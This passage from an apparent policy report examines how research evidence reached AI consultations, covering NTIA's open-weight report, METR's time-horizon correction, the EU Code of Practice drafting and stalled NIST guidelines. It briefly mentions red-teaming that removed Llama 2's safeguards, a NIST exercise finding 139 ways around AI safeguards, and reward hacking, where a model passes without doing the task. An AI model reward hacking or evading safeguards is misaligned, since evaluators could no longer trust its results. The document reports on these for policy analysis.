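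In 2008 Amber Watt and colleagues compared rapid and full reviews of four medical procedures and found that their main conclusions did not differ much. Four topics are too few to show how often a rapid review would mislead. In 2019 Iain Marshall and colleagues recalculated the results of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of health research, as if the reviewers had taken various shortcuts. Searching only PubMed, a large medical database, changed the results least, but it still changed the estimated effect by a fifth or more in about 10% of reviews. Depending on the shortcut, between 6.5% and 38.6% of results gained or lost statistical significance. Losing it was more common, so a shortcut is more likely to make a review miss an effect than report a false one.

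These figures may be too optimistic for AI. Much of the evidence on AI safety is in preprints, company reports and blog posts, and no single database covers them as well as PubMed covers medicine. A team doing a rapid review for a consultation should list the sources it skipped and keep its search terms, so that it or someone else can complete the review for the next draft.

### The 2024 consultation on open-weight models

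A quick paper can influence an official report without any new experiment. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. Developers cannot recall these models once people have downloaded the weights, and users can remove the safeguards. The department assigned the report to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which opened a consultation on 21 February 2024 and gave the public 35 days, until 27 March, to comment (NTIA, 2024).

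*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 25 researchers on the same question, is dated six days into that window. It argued that officials should look at the marginal risk of open models by comparing them with both closed models and existing tools. The researchers could hardly have written it in six days, but Biden's order had given them almost four months' notice of the question.

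Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a misuse risk. A researcher identifies the threat, describes first the risk and then the defences that exist without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete. In their own brief analyses, they found low added risk from tools that search for software vulnerabilities and considerable risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent.

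The method has the weakness that Casper and colleagues saw in high standards of evidence, since a real risk counts as unproven if nobody has studied it properly. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't deal with risks nobody has thought of. Several of them worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, though others came from universities with no such stake.

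NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July, 125 days after the window closed. The report is organised around marginal risk, and its notes cite the paper by Kapoor and colleagues for the idea. The notes also quote more than a dozen comments in favour of the approach, including one from Bommasani and co-authors and one from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that named Kapoor and colleagues. The argument therefore reached NTIA both directly and through other people's comments, and the second route is easier when the paper comes out while commenters are still writing. Since so many groups agreed, though, NTIA might have chosen the same approach without the paper.

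NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, and its fact sheet advised against restricting the models then available.

NTIA was less careful in its claims about biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It stated flatly that no current model gave people more help than the internet did, yet on the same page it called the comparison with search engines and closed models unclear. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies that found no significant advantage over the internet, but both were too small to rule out a moderate one.

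NTIA also explained that evidence on this subject tends to come late because researchers mostly test models that developers have already released, so proof of a danger may arrive only after the weights are public. NTIA suggested watching the best closed models as an early warning, because open models usually match them within months or years. Commenters' estimates of the gap ranged from about six months to a year and a half. A team that tests a closed model today may therefore have evidence about next year's open models in time for a decision.

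The report's appendix includes an example decision table that matches findings to responses. One axis is the level of training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other is how hard the materials are to obtain. A team could design a trial to place a model in that table, and officials would know beforehand which options went with each result.

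In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report, and that July his AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Some monitoring has continued; in September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But the change of administration affected policy on open models more than any study in the consultation did.

### A study without the comparison it needed

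One of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues assessed appeared in October 2023, the month of Biden's order. For that study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) held a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The participants asked openly malicious questions of two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary one and one with its safeguards removed. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

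The design could show that removing the safeguards changed the model's answers, but not whether participants learned more than they would have from a search engine, because no group used only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues marked four of their six steps as missing from the study, including evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but can't on its own show an increased risk.

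The blog post *Propaganda or Science* criticised the evidence in a policy paper that favoured banning powerful open models. It checked every citation on biological risk and found that the best evidence came from statements by Anthropic, based on data that outsiders could not see. The rest, the post argued, came down to a single experiment with no control group.

One member of the hackathon team, who posts as "a g", replied that a search-engine control "would have substantially increased the methodological rigor of the paper". The team had discussed including one beforehand and decided against it, but was now considering adding one. A late control would be better than none, but it would involve different people working under different conditions, and the researchers would already know the first group's results.

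Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about future models, so a finding that Llama 2 was no better than a search engine would not have refuted them. It would have given them a baseline against which later studies could measure newer models. Giving half the participants only a search engine need not have lengthened the event. The estimates would have been less precise, but readers could have seen by how much. NTIA's section on these weapons cites a red-team study by the think tank RAND three times and does not cite the hackathon. NTIA doesn't explain the choice, but a study without an internet comparison was of little use to a report organised around marginal risk.

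### METR's correction

METR publishes its time horizons early and is open about their uncertainty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation typically takes one to two weeks or more, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day. The rest of the time is spent setting up the model, restarting failed runs and having people check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task. METR publishes the analysis code and data, and lists every update with its date on the page.

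METR saves time by limiting the number of tasks. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors wrote that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). Even with the larger set, the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

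METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's code penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. This overstated the horizon for the strongest models, whose 50% point lay near the longest tasks in the set, because a flatter curve crossed 50% at a longer task length.

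METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time horizon chart on 20 February and corrected an error in its estimates on 3 March. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. On 20 March, METR (2026) explained the error and examined what else might be wrong.

| Source of uncertainty | Likely effect on recent 50% horizons |
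|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| Errors in the estimated length of tasks | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| The corrected mistake | Up to 20% lower |

The effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Most would lower the published figure for a leading model, so a cautious official would treat that figure as more likely too high than too low. The mistake was smaller than the uncertainty METR had already reported, so someone who had cited the full range would have had little to retract, even though the central figure was up to a quarter too high.

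At a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut is equivalent to about five and a half weeks of progress:

log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) × 4 months ≈ 1.3 months

If METR had held its estimates back for two months to look for mistakes, officials would have relied on older figures, which understated the newest models' abilities by more than the mistake overstated them. These estimates go out of date quickly, so publishing early and correcting the mistake in public was the better choice. This reasoning would not excuse a mistake in a figure that legislators were about to write into a statute, because a statute is harder to correct.

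Publishing early also had drawbacks. METR's January estimate of an 89-day doubling time came from the uncorrected model. The correction lowered recent results more than older ones, so the true doubling time is probably somewhat longer. Anyone who had quoted a February estimate in NIST's consultation on AI agents had six days after the correction to submit a new one. Readers also miss caveats. In January one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many readers overstate how precise the measurements are.

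### When to submit preliminary findings

A team should submit a preliminary finding if the final one will miss the effective deadline and both ends of the preliminary finding's interval support the same change to the text. Suppose the team studying SB 53's incident-reporting deadline has decided in advance that three days is workable if developers knew the required facts within that time in more than half of incidents. It plans to examine 60 incidents and has finished 20, taken in random order.

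If developers met the mark in 16 of the 20, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%, which is entirely above half, so the team can submit. If they met it in 12 of the 20, the interval runs from about 36% to 81%, and the team should send its method and the date of its final result without recommending a deadline. The random order matters because the easiest incidents to find may also be the ones developers handled best.

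The standard of evidence can be lower when acting on a wrong finding would do little harm. Weak evidence of a new kind of attack may be enough to ask NIST to mention it in a draft, but it isn't enough to ask a legislature to ban a product. The standard should be higher for reassuring results, because officials may read "no significant difference" as "no difference".

Testing results early also raises the risk of a false positive. If a trial team tests for an effect after a quarter of its participants have finished and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 9%. The team can set a stricter standard for the early test, or report the confidence interval without claiming significance. A statistician outside the team should run the early analysis, so that the people scoring later participants don't know which group is ahead.

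The label belongs in the submission's first paragraph. For the incident study, it could read:

> This preliminary result, dated 1 March 2027, is based on 20 of 60 planned incidents, taken in random order. Developers knew the required facts within three days in 16 of the 20 (80%; 95% interval 56% to 94%). We chose the measure and the 50% mark before collecting data. The result has not yet had outside review. The final result is due on 1 June 2027, and we will post corrections on the study's page.

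If the team tested AI models, the preliminary version should also give the model versions and test dates. The range should be in the same sentence as the headline figure, because officials often copy only one sentence. The team should keep a list of everyone who received the preliminary version and send them all the final result, especially if the answer has changed.

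## Supplying evidence while the EU Code of Practice was being drafted

The EU's Code of Practice is a useful case study because the Commission published the drafts and most of the dates during drafting. The 13 chairs and vice-chairs, divided among four working groups, revised the text after each round of comments. Meanwhile, two research teams studied the safety measures under discussion. One ran the expert survey described earlier, and the other released its results about three weeks after the last comments were due.

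### The drafting calendar

The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If it wasn't finished by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. The MediaLaws legal commentary *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints the clause.

The AI Office opened a public consultation on 30 July 2024 and planned to close it on 10 September. Euronews (2024) reported that ten trade associations said six weeks during the summer recess was too short and asked for at least two more weeks. The office extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Extension of EU consultation for AI Code of Conduct* (2024). It received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people then took part in an online kick-off meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

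The last column of the table counts the days from the close of comments to the next published text.

| Round | Comments opened | Comments closed | Days open | Days to next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | 30 July 2024 | 18 September 2024 | 50 | 57 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |

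Comment windows were open on 110 of the 345 days between the start of the consultation and the publication of the Code on 10 July 2025. The three windows for commenting on a draft totalled 60 days, and the longest included Christmas and New Year.

The experts who chaired the working groups had 21 days to write a second draft in response to 354 written submissions on the first. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they explained that they had mostly clarified the text and added detail, and warned that an unchanged passage might be one they had not yet addressed. A researcher whose comment had no visible effect in December therefore had good reason to send it again in January.

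The chairs expected to consider larger changes before the third draft, and they had 55 days to do so. A finding that would add or remove a whole commitment was therefore most useful by 15 January, three and a half months before the legal deadline. By March the chairs were focusing on simplifying the structure and clarifying the wording, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

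The last gap was the longest, with the final text appearing 102 days after comments closed and 69 days after the legal due date. When the third draft came out, the Commission expected to finish in May, so researchers could not have planned a study around the extra weeks.

### Ways in for a researcher

Only members of the plenary, the full group of participants, could comment on the drafts through the official survey. Applications to join closed on 25 August 2024, according to the European Commission's call for participants (2024). Academics and other independent experts could apply, but they had only 26 days, all but two of them in August. The first draft appeared 81 days after the deadline, so researchers who first heard of the Code then were too late to apply.

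| Channel | Who could use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Companies, civil society groups, rights holders and academics | It closed before a draft existed |
| Survey on each draft | Plenary participants, with one reply per organisation | Short answers |
| Working group meetings | Plenary participants | Few chances to speak |
| Provider workshops | Companies that develop general-purpose models | Closed to outside researchers |
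| Published papers and posts | Anyone | The chairs might not read them |

The survey on the first draft allowed only short answers. In the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), participants rated each measure on a four-point scale from "remove it" to "close to where it needs to be". They could also explain the rating, suggest changes and propose a key performance indicator (KPI), a specific sign the AI Office could use to check that a company had done what it promised. Each answer on transparency and copyright could be up to 2,000 characters long, but the limit for the list of systemic risks and for risk identification was 500 characters, or about 80 words.

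Participants could upload supporting documents at the end of the form. It was probably best to state the finding in two sentences with a page reference and attach the full paper. The AI Office kept responses confidential, so outsiders can't tell which studies the chairs received or compare a submission with the next draft. NIST, by contrast, published the comments on its AI agent request.

Participants had little more opportunity to present evidence in meetings. Each working group had about 300 members, and only ten preselected people could speak at a meeting, according to MediaLaws. The others answered polls or wrote questions in advance. *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that participants could vote for one another's questions and that the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, wrote the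 report with LobbyControl, another campaign group, and relied partly on anonymous insiders. A question about a technical finding on evaluation methods would have needed many votes to reach the top ten.

Model providers had a more direct route, because the chairs met them in dedicated workshops. These began on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and a fourth set took place in the week of 24 March 2025. About half the invited companies were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The Commission had promised to share the minutes with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it had not done so by the time of the organisation's report.

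The AI Act partly explains the difference in access. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers to help write a code, while civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the office to include civil society.

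Researchers outside the plenary still had ways to supply evidence. The chairs' names were public, and they wrote in the second draft that they continued to draw on new literature about AI governance. Brundage posted his comments, *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on his own website. He thought the text was becoming more specific and coherent, which suggested to him that the feedback process was working reasonably well.

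### Questions the drafters left open

The chairs put boxes of open questions throughout the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and several of those questions suited a quick study.

The chairs asked who counts as an appropriate external evaluator and how the Code should allow for the "current immaturity of the industry". A team could have listed the organisations able to test advanced models, with their staff sizes and the risks they cover. For incident reporting, the chairs asked whether to borrow the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lawmakers had written for AI systems, or to create a new one for models. A team could have applied both definitions to publicly known incidents and shown which ones each would miss.

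Neither study would have been easy to finish in the 14 days of the first comment round. But comments on the second draft closed 62 days after the first draft appeared, which was long enough for a small document comparison. A team that took up the November questions and aimed for the January deadline, the more useful of the two, could have met it.

The chairs also assumed that only a few companies and models would fall under the rules on systemic risk, and said they might have to change future drafts significantly if that was wrong. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, reported that the drafters had expected between 5 and 15 providers, while about 33 models exceeded the compute threshold. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because one company can have several models. A careful count of the companies in late 2024 could have tested the assumption while the chairs were still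 willing to change the Code's structure.

### A survey ready for the first draft

Uuk and colleagues designed their survey with the Code in mind and began it before the AI Office opened its consultation.

They started by collecting possible safety measures from academic papers, company policies and government documents. Before their June workshop, held at a conference in California, 15 attendees rated an early list of 37 measures. The team used those ratings and the workshop discussion to refine the list to 27. It then invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to take a survey. Seventy-six (25%) completed it.

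The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of systemic risk, and chose the ten they thought would work best together. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. The team told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

These eight measures scored highest overall. The ranges below show the lowest and highest levels of expert agreement across the risks.

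| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% to 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% to 86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62% to 87% |
| Outside review of how companies test their models | 63% to 83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66% to 75% |
| Risk committees and similar internal structures | 59% to 79% |
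| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51% to 84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51% to 78% |

Nearly two-thirds of the experts included independent audits in their ten preferred measures. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The experts had the most doubt about identity checks on users, which 9% called infeasible.

#### How far to trust the result

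The sample had too few people from companies that would have to carry out the measures. Industry experts made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who responded. That works out to about 6 of 52 industry experts responding (12%), compared with 31 of 114 academics (27%) and 30 of 103 people from nonprofits (29%).

A simple calculation shows how much this imbalance might matter. Nine more industry respondents would have brought the sector up to its intended share. Suppose all nine had disagreed that incident reporting would help with the risk on which it scored lowest. Support would then have fallen from 70% to 62%:

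53 ÷ (76 + 9) ≈ 62%

The lowest score for independent audits would have fallen from 62% to 55%. Both would still have had majority support, so the shortage of industry respondents alone doesn't overturn the ranking. The shortage could matter more for judging feasibility, because people who run these systems may know of obstacles that academics don't.

The survey's instructions are a bigger problem because experts rated measures assuming ideal conditions, while the chairs had to write rules for companies that might do the minimum and a regulator that was still hiring. Several respondents said a measure's value depended on how companies implemented it and who checked. Uuk and colleagues also warned against treating agreement as support for adopting a measure, because the survey did not ask respondents to weigh costs.

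The survey team collected answers in August and thought this had probably reduced participation, because many people were on holiday. Another 29 people started the long questionnaire but did not finish it. Waiting until September might have produced a larger sample, but would have pushed the results further into the drafting period.

The study's lead author and two other authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation. Another author, Rishi Bommasani, became a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright. According to a footnote, the survey began before his appointment and was unrelated to it. His group was not responsible for audits or incident reporting, which makes a direct effect on those measures less likely, though he could have mentioned the results to colleagues.

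#### Whether it arrived in time

The paper carries the same date as the first draft, but it may not have been public that day. Its preprint number is from December, which suggests that it went online after the first round of comments had closed. It was still early enough for comments on the second draft. The team could also have sent preliminary rankings to the summer consultation, which stayed open more than two weeks into September.

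The first draft, on 14 November, already contained the survey's leading recommendations, including independent testing before release, risk assessment throughout a model's life, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Publishing the survey by that date would therefore not have added them. The survey could help the chairs defend these measures against later objections, but many of the draft's open questions were about how to apply them. A survey on who was qualified to audit a model, or which near misses companies should report, would have been closer to what the chairs needed.

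### A comparison released after comments closed

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), the second team, used the third draft as their framework. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, they searched companies' public documents for promises or practices similar to the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, numbered II.1 to II.16. These documents included frontier safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, and model cards, which describe a particular model and its tests. They came from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

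For each measure under a commitment, the team copied the relevant passages. It found passages from at least five companies for most measures. The comparison was relevant to companies' complaint at the time that the Code would impose excessive new burdens. If five developers had already publicly described a practice, a sixth would find it harder to call the practice unreasonable.

The evidence has limits. A relevant quotation may describe something weaker than the Code required, and a published promise doesn't prove that a company keeps it. Five companies out of more than a dozen may also be a minority. Some companies may follow practices they have never described publicly, so the comparison may understate what firms already do. Stelling and colleagues said they were not judging legal compliance or recommending what the Code should contain.

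The team could not have started the final matching before 11 March, when the third draft introduced those 16 commitments. Comments closed 19 days later, but the team took about six weeks. It could have done most of the searching earlier, since the second draft already covered many of the same subjects. A team with quotations already sorted by subject, such as incident reporting or model security, might have matched them to the new numbering before comments closed.

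The study was late by the formal calendar, but it came about eleven weeks before the final text. It suited that stage unusually well because the chairs were finishing existing clauses and were unlikely to add new ones, and evidence that companies already did what a clause required could help keep it in the text. Since the survey had closed, someone had to bring the study to the chairs' attention, which was easier for people who already knew them.

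The final Code had 12 commitments instead of 18, and ten of the 12 were on safety and security, so the comparison's numbering went out of date on 10 July. The Oxford institute that hosts the paper dated its summary 11 July, but the summary still described the third draft. The quotations remained useful to anyone willing to match them to the new text.

### What changed between the drafts

External evaluation and incident reporting were both among the experts' favourites, but they fared differently.

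| Text | External evaluation | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Sufficient independent testing before release, and access for outside testers afterwards | Processes to track and report serious incidents and near misses |
| Second draft | A commitment of its own | A commitment of its own |
| Third draft | Narrower, with a grace period to November 2025 | Included |
| Final Code | Required only in specific circumstances | Processes for reporting serious incidents promptly |

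LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, describes how the third draft narrowed outside evaluations. Prović, who works at the AI Office, describes the conditions in the final text. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the details of independent evaluation ended up in an appendix to the safety chapter.

Whistleblower protections shrank as well. Earlier drafts had a section on them, but the final text only refers to the existing EU directive, which Prović thinks would probably not cover employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers' staff work.

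#### Law, lobbying or research

The Act probably explains most of the difference. It explicitly requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The chairs quoted that sentence above their measure in the first draft, and they could not have left incident reporting out, however heavy the lobbying. For independent testing, they could cite only the general duty to assess risks and a recital (an explanatory paragraph) that mentions external testing as one possibility alongside internal testing. Companies could plausibly argue that a broad requirement for outside evaluation went beyond the law.

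Google and Microsoft sent EU governments papers arguing that the Code's requirements exceeded the scope of the Act, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, though much less fiercely than the copyright rules. The chairs narrowed the external evaluation requirement in the third draft, after the January provider workshops and these public criticisms, so lobbying may have influenced how much they narrowed it.

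But in November the chairs had already asked when independent assessment before release might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", and whether there were enough capable evaluators. Drafters with those doubts might reasonably have narrowed the measure without any pressure from companies.

The clearest sign of lobbying is that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list of systemic risks to the optional one, and the third draft made the change. Uuk and colleagues had taken harmful bias and discrimination from the AI Act's own examples of systemic risk, so the law doesn't easily explain the move. But the chairs may have had a reason other than lobbying, because the Act also says that a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too.

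None of these changes can be visibly traced to research. If expert opinion had decided them, independent audits and whistleblower protections should have lasted as well as incident reporting did. The survey may have helped in ways that aren't visible because submissions were confidential, for example by discouraging the chairs from removing external evaluation altogether, but the drafts can be explained without it.

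A finding about a measure with a weak legal basis should come with an argument that the law permits the measure. Otherwise, even strong evidence that the measure works may not help a drafter who doubts that the law allows it.

#### Indicators that disappeared

The key performance indicators (KPIs) show the risk of spending effort on a provisional part of a draft. In November the AI Office asked participants to propose KPIs for a series of measures. In December the chairs strongly encouraged comments on the example KPIs they had added to the second draft, but the third draft, in March, had no KPIs.

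Someone who spent the winter testing whether a particular indicator could detect poor compliance therefore saw that indicator dropped from the draft within weeks. The chairs had called the indicators preliminary, but few participants could have guessed that all of them would be removed. MediaLaws reports that in August 2025 the Commission accepted their absence from the final Code and encouraged participants to consider developing some later. A well-designed test of an indicator could therefore still be useful in a revision of the Code.

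### Complaints about the process

Companies and their critics agreed that the process was rushed. After the trade associations' protest in August 2024, the European Writers' Council, which represents authors, called the procedure "rushed" and "highly inappropriate" in a private complaint to the responsible commissioner. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. The third draft arrived about three weeks late, without an explanation beforehand.

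The chairs writing the Code were also short of time, and admitted in both of the first two drafts that this had kept them from producing more detailed proposals. Brundage thought they were struggling to keep up with an "insane schedule".

The pace favored large companies, which could assign several people to read each draft, while many civil society groups relied on one or two for the whole process. MediaLaws adds that the schedule excluded people who could not give full working days to reviewing and commenting. Academics with teaching duties would have had a similar problem, particularly in a 14-day window near the end of term.

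Access caused a sharper dispute. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the headcount, since about 350 of the nearly 400 approved organisations had no access to the provider workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory replied that numbers mattered less than direct contact with the chairs. Civil society groups had their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, said organisers told them then that only minor changes were possible.

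Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's July 2024 announcement of dedicated workshops for providers. His denial is more convincing if it means that the unequal access was public from the start and had a basis in the Act, which also requires providers to follow the Code.

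The accusations continued during the final, unscheduled months. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had met separately with leading US companies and shown them the latest text before other participants saw it. The article is an opinion piece and does not document the meetings, but Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a nonprofit. If they were right, a researcher commenting in June would have had to work from a draft more than three months old.

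The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Sources told the groups that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. The consulting firms had business links with companies including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties did not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups planned to take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A chair might see only a consultant's summary of a researcher's submission, so the submission's main finding had to make sense in one sentence.

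Some participants doubted that staying was worthwhile. Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom organisation, withdrew. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though their participation might make it look more widely supported than it was.

Companies also had influence that researchers lacked, because the Commission wanted the largest developers to sign the Code and they were free to refuse. Meta said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. In April the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the Code. By then the chairs had to consider which wording companies would accept as well as which measures worked, and studies like the two described here addressed only part of that problem. The count of existing company practices was the more relevant of the two, because it showed which clauses companies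 could accept without changing much.

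## When windows slip, close or open without notice

The EU's Code of Practice came out ten weeks late, but researchers who had prepared evidence for it still had a document to respond to. Other plans have been disrupted more. Since 2024, a US president has revoked an order on AI while related guidelines were open for comment, and British ministers have delayed a promised AI bill for more than two years. After a single incident in July 2026, officials in both countries began writing new rules within months.

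### A draft that lost its backing

On 15 January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that later became CAISI, released a second draft of its guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, with comments due by 15 March (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*). On 20 January, with 54 days of the comment window left, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute was set up in the weeks after that order, and on 21 January Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the future of its roughly 30 staff was in doubt.

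The comment window stayed open, so anyone halfway through a response had to guess whether it was worth finishing. The first round gave some reason for hope. After receiving input from more than 70 experts on its July 2024 draft, NIST added appendices on model evaluation, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risk. Two groups with different interests claimed some credit. The AI Alliance, an industry-led group that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) noted that several changes matched the centre's earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. Both groups were judging their own influence, but such claims are easy to check when both drafts are public.

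Organisations kept commenting after the revocation, including the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and the Center for AI Policy. NIST has apparently never finished the document. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, lists no event after the close of comments. A year later, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for these documents, still showed the second draft with its expired deadline. NIST also seems not to have published a summary of the comments like the one Riggs and colleagues wrote for the responses about AI agents.

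NIST still cited the unfinished draft in its January 2026 request for information on AI agents, as guidance for developers on managing misuse. The agency was therefore relying on a document that included changes made in response to first-round comments, while second-round comments had led to no visible changes. NIST returned to the subject in November 2026 with its draft on measuring uplift, 20 months after the earlier window had closed. In the meantime, it published another report in the same numbered series, based on workshops and a literature review, and CAISI evaluated a Chinese open-weight model in April 2026.

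Commenters who reused work they had written for other purposes lost the least. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a letter dated the day before comments closed, the Institute for Security and Technology submitted parts of four of its reports. Three were already public and the fourth was due that month. A working group of 20 people from AI companies, universities and civil society had contributed to two of the four. If NIST had never opened the letter, the institute would have lost only a few days' work, since it would still have had the reports.

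A finished study can also go unpublished if someone else controls its release. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an exercise that NIST ran in October 2024 with the company Humane Intelligence. About 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. They also found some categories in NIST's own risk framework too vague to use. According to people who spoke to WIRED, officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The findings would have been useful in July 2025, when the administration's AI Action Plan called for this kind of testing and ordered changes to NIST's framework.

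The account relies on unnamed sources, and NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation. Researchers who work with an agency can protect themselves by agreeing in writing, before they start, that they may publish the results after a fixed period.

A cancelled plan can also return quickly. On 21 May 2026 Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and Axios (2026) published the draft the next day. In June he signed an order for a voluntary framework with the developers of the most advanced models, according to *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Jones Walker. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models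 remains hidden*. Researchers who gave up in May would have missed the drafting period, though even those who kept working had no public framework text to comment on.

### Congress, the president and state laws

A researcher who times a study to a state bill also depends on Congress, which can override state laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). If the ban had passed, it could have stopped California from enforcing SB 53.

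The push for pre-emption continued despite the size of the defeat. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) argues against pre-emption and recalls that Cruz called his idea "not at all dead" in September. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatened some federal broadband funding for states with AI laws the administration considered onerous.

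Work under Trump's order also ran late. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the offending state laws and created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The task force existed by January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July, seven months after the order. Researchers who had stopped working on state bills in December would have missed it.

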